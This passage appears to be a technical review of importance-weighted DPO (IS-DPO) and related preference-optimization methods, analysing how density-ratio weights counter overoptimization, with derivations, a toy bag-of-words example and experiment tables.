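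The loss is the same for A and B, so which one training produces depends on how the model's shared parameters change. Fisch and colleagues show this for a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently. If the winner is "the sky is blue" and the loser is "the sky is green", training makes "blue" more likely in every position, and eventually nearly all the probability goes to "blue blue blue blue". Rafailov and colleagues saw similar behavior in a small recurrent network trained on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

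Fresh samples from the policy reduce overoptimization. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained policies with the IPO loss either offline, on a fixed dataset, or online, on the policy's own new responses, labelled by a preference model fitted to the same dataset. Both kinds of training overoptimized, but the online runs generally did better at equal KL divergence and peaked higher on all four tasks. Neither wider coverage nor better responses convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when its data was close to the starting policy's own responses.

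### Where the ratio enters the loss

Nguyen and colleagues call their weighted loss IS-DPO. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the log ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the winner and the loser. DPO computes both at every step, because its score is $\beta(a_w-a_l)$. IS-DPO also uses their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IS-DPO}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_{w,i}-a_{l,i})\big),\qquad w_i=\min\big(e^{a_{w,i}+a_{l,i}},\,\epsilon\big).$$

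The difference can't distinguish policy A from policy B, but the sum can. The pair's weight is 0.04 under A and 0.0001 under B.

Nguyen and colleagues motivate the weight by what it does to regularization. With $\Delta=a_w-a_l$, the DPO loss near the starting point is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\;\approx\;\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\Delta^2.$$

The middle term pushes winners above losers, and the last one holds the policy back. If the current policy wrote the pairs, the gradient of the average $\Delta^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so DPO includes a KL penalty. If the reference model wrote them, the average $\Delta^2$ is twice the variance of the log ratio over the reference model's responses. This variance doesn't change when every recorded response loses probability by the same factor, so the last term doesn't penalize a move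 from A to B. Multiplying by the density ratio restores the KL gradient, as long as the reference model can write everything the policy can.

They checked this on a problem with four possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Without weights, the gradient of the squared term soon turned away from the KL gradient as $\beta$ fell, and could even point the opposite way. With weights, it stayed close to the KL gradient's direction at every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. But the reference model gives every response here a probability of at least 0.1, so none are missing from the data, whereas a text dataset never covers the possible responses this well.

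The theorem treats the weight as a constant when taking the gradient, as Zhou and colleagues do in WPO. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether the training code does the same. This matters because, at $\beta=0.1$, the weighted loss of the pair in the table is 0.019 under policy A and 0.00005 under policy B, so training would favor B if the gradient passed through the weight.

The paper is also inconsistent about clipping, since its printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and $\epsilon$, which would be a floor, while its abstract describes clipping to a maximum. The loss above uses a maximum because a floor would keep abandoned pairs in training and contradict Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of their results.

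Two of the three datasets in the experiments, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, consist largely of text from other models, and this ratio isn't a correct importance weight for that text. IS-DPO gives every pair a weight of 1 at the first step because the policy and the reference model start out identical. It corrects for the policy's movement during training but not for any earlier mismatch between the policy and the data.

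### Experiments on summaries and dialogue

Nguyen and colleagues started from a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on example answers. For summarization, they trained a gold model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with human choices on 75.2% of validation pairs. Training ran for two epochs with three seeds, at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

They compared IS-DPO with DPO and three remedies: RPO, which adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO; Length-DPO, which penalizes long answers; and $\chi$PO. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose $\chi$PO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, where they argue that the KL penalty is too weak. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL penalty uses the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while a chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself. $\chi$PO combines both penalties by changing one function in the DPO loss.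 In theory, the amount of data $\chi$PO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than on the worst-covered policy that training might consider. Huang and colleagues also prove that an RPO-style fine-tuning term gives no such guarantee for general language models.

The gain from IS-DPO was largest at $\beta=0.01$, the weakest penalty. DPO, RPO and Length-DPO reached their best win rates after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. $\chi$PO and IS-DPO avoided this decline. IS-DPO's win rate stayed flat or kept rising in the second epoch, at a much lower KL divergence. IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at every $\beta$.

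For dialogue, they trained for one epoch at $\beta=0.05$. The table gives win rates in percent, except for MT-bench, which is reported as a score. The first two columns compare answers with the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, with standard deviations over three seeds. The last two columns are for models trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini did all the grading that used a language model.

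| Method | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, language model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

On Anthropic's data, IS-DPO beat DPO by almost 3 points according to both judges, several times the difference expected from variation between seeds. However, the language model judged only 256 prompts, which adds about 2.8 points of noise to each win rate. Some of that noise cancels if every method answered the same prompts. The UltraFeedback results are too close to rank the methods. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scores 0.52 points above DPO and 0.52 points below $\chi$PO, and each gap equals about four of the 805 questions.

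The clipping ablation, on summarization, also used three seeds. Raising the maximum weight let the policy move further and increased its win rate, which was highest, at about 92%, with $\log\epsilon=1$ (a maximum weight of 2.7). That setting also had the highest KL divergence, so the ablation can't separate the effect of better weighting from the effect of moving the policy further.

### Does the weight correct the loss or stop the training?

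A pair of responses gets a lower weight when the policy becomes less likely to generate them. The average ratio on the recorded responses fell during training, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a form of early stopping that needs no evaluation set. Early stopping would reduce overoptimization even if the weights didn't bring the loss closer to the online one.

The bag-of-words model shows how strong this limiting effect can be. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words, the reference model picks each with equal probability, and the only training pair is the one about the sky. DPO raises the parameter for "blue" by $\delta$ and lowers the one for "green" by $\delta$.

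| $\delta$ | Probability of the winner relative to the start | Probability of "blue blue blue blue" | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10^{-12}$ | 1 |
| 5 | 86 | 0.03% | 0.34 |
| 5.8 | 106 | 0.4% | 0.10 |
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 0.003 |
| 8 | 12 | 32% | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 84% | $10^{-11}$ |

A larger $\delta$ always lowers the DPO loss, so plain DPO goes through every row. With the weight and ordinary gradient descent, training nearly halts soon after the winner's probability peaks. Since there is only one pair, the weight can't have shifted emphasis between pairs. Its whole benefit comes from slowing training, and stopping plain DPO at $\delta=5.8$ would give the same policy.

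With many pairs, the ratio acts as both a correction and a brake. In the example with terse, detailed and padded responses, weights clipped at 2.7 raise the share of the total weight on pairs with at least one padded response from 10% to 58%, while exact weights raise it to 84%. Clipping also lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.38, because it reduces the large weights and leaves the small ones unchanged. It therefore weakens the correction more than the brake.

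The distance at which IS-DPO stopped also suggests a brake. With the weakest penalty, the square root of the KL divergence levelled off at about 5.5, which is 30 nats per response. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold, estimating the online loss at that distance would take around $e^{60}$ pairs. The weighted loss can't have been a good estimate of it by then. (The appendix prints the KL estimator with one fraction upside down. This is probably a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the true divergence would be at most about 3.3 nats and a correction would be feasible.)

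Redistribution of weight between pairs probably contributed to IS-DPO's results, at least under stronger penalties. At $\beta=0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and got a better win rate, and slowing training alone can't move a policy further. Nguyen and colleagues also used AdamW, which rescales its steps, so a slow, uniform fall in the weights would barely shrink the steps.

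The published runs don't show how much each effect of the weight contributes, because the only ablation varies the ceiling. Three controls would help. The simplest is plain DPO stopped at the KL divergence where IS-DPO levels off. A second run could give every pair in a batch the batch's average weight, which keeps the weight's slowing effect on training but removes the redistribution among pairs. A third could rescale the weights to average 1 in each batch, which keeps the redistribution and removes most of the slowing, if the batches are large enough that rescaling doesn't itself act as clipping. Comparing the gold scores of all three with IS-DPO's at equal KL divergence would show which effect of the weight reduces overoptimization.

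Even an exact density ratio doesn't bring the policy back once it writes mostly unseen text, because the recorded pairs then have almost no weight and no term in the loss refers to the unseen text. To bring it back, Fisch and colleagues propose penalizing the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, which grows when the policy gives low probability to text the reference model would write. In the first example, this divergence is 0.97 nats for policy A and 2.41 for policy B. Fisch and colleagues' methods did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased, and better when the data were biased toward longer or shorter summaries.

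### Three ways to weight a pair

Plain DPO, WPO and IS-DPO differ mainly in what they assume about the data.

| | Plain DPO | Likelihood weighting (WPO) | Ratio weighting (IS-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to know | Probabilities under the policy and the reference model | The same | The same, and that the reference model wrote the pairs |
| Weights at the first step | 1 for every pair | Higher for text the policy finds likely | 1 for every pair |
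| Weights later in training | 1 for every pair | Follow how typical the text is of the current policy | Follow how far the policy has moved toward or away from the text |
| Trains as if the data were | The recorded pairs | Recorded pairs tilted toward text that the policy finds likely | The current policy's own pairs, as far as the data and the ceiling allow |

WPO's weight is useful from the first training step on pairs that other models wrote. The density ratio is better justified for pairs sampled from the reference model, and it doesn't change the loss until the policy moves away from that model. Nguyen and colleagues didn't include WPO among their baselines, and Zhou and colleagues tested different models on a different version of AlpacaEval's win rate, so the two sets of results can't show which weight works better.
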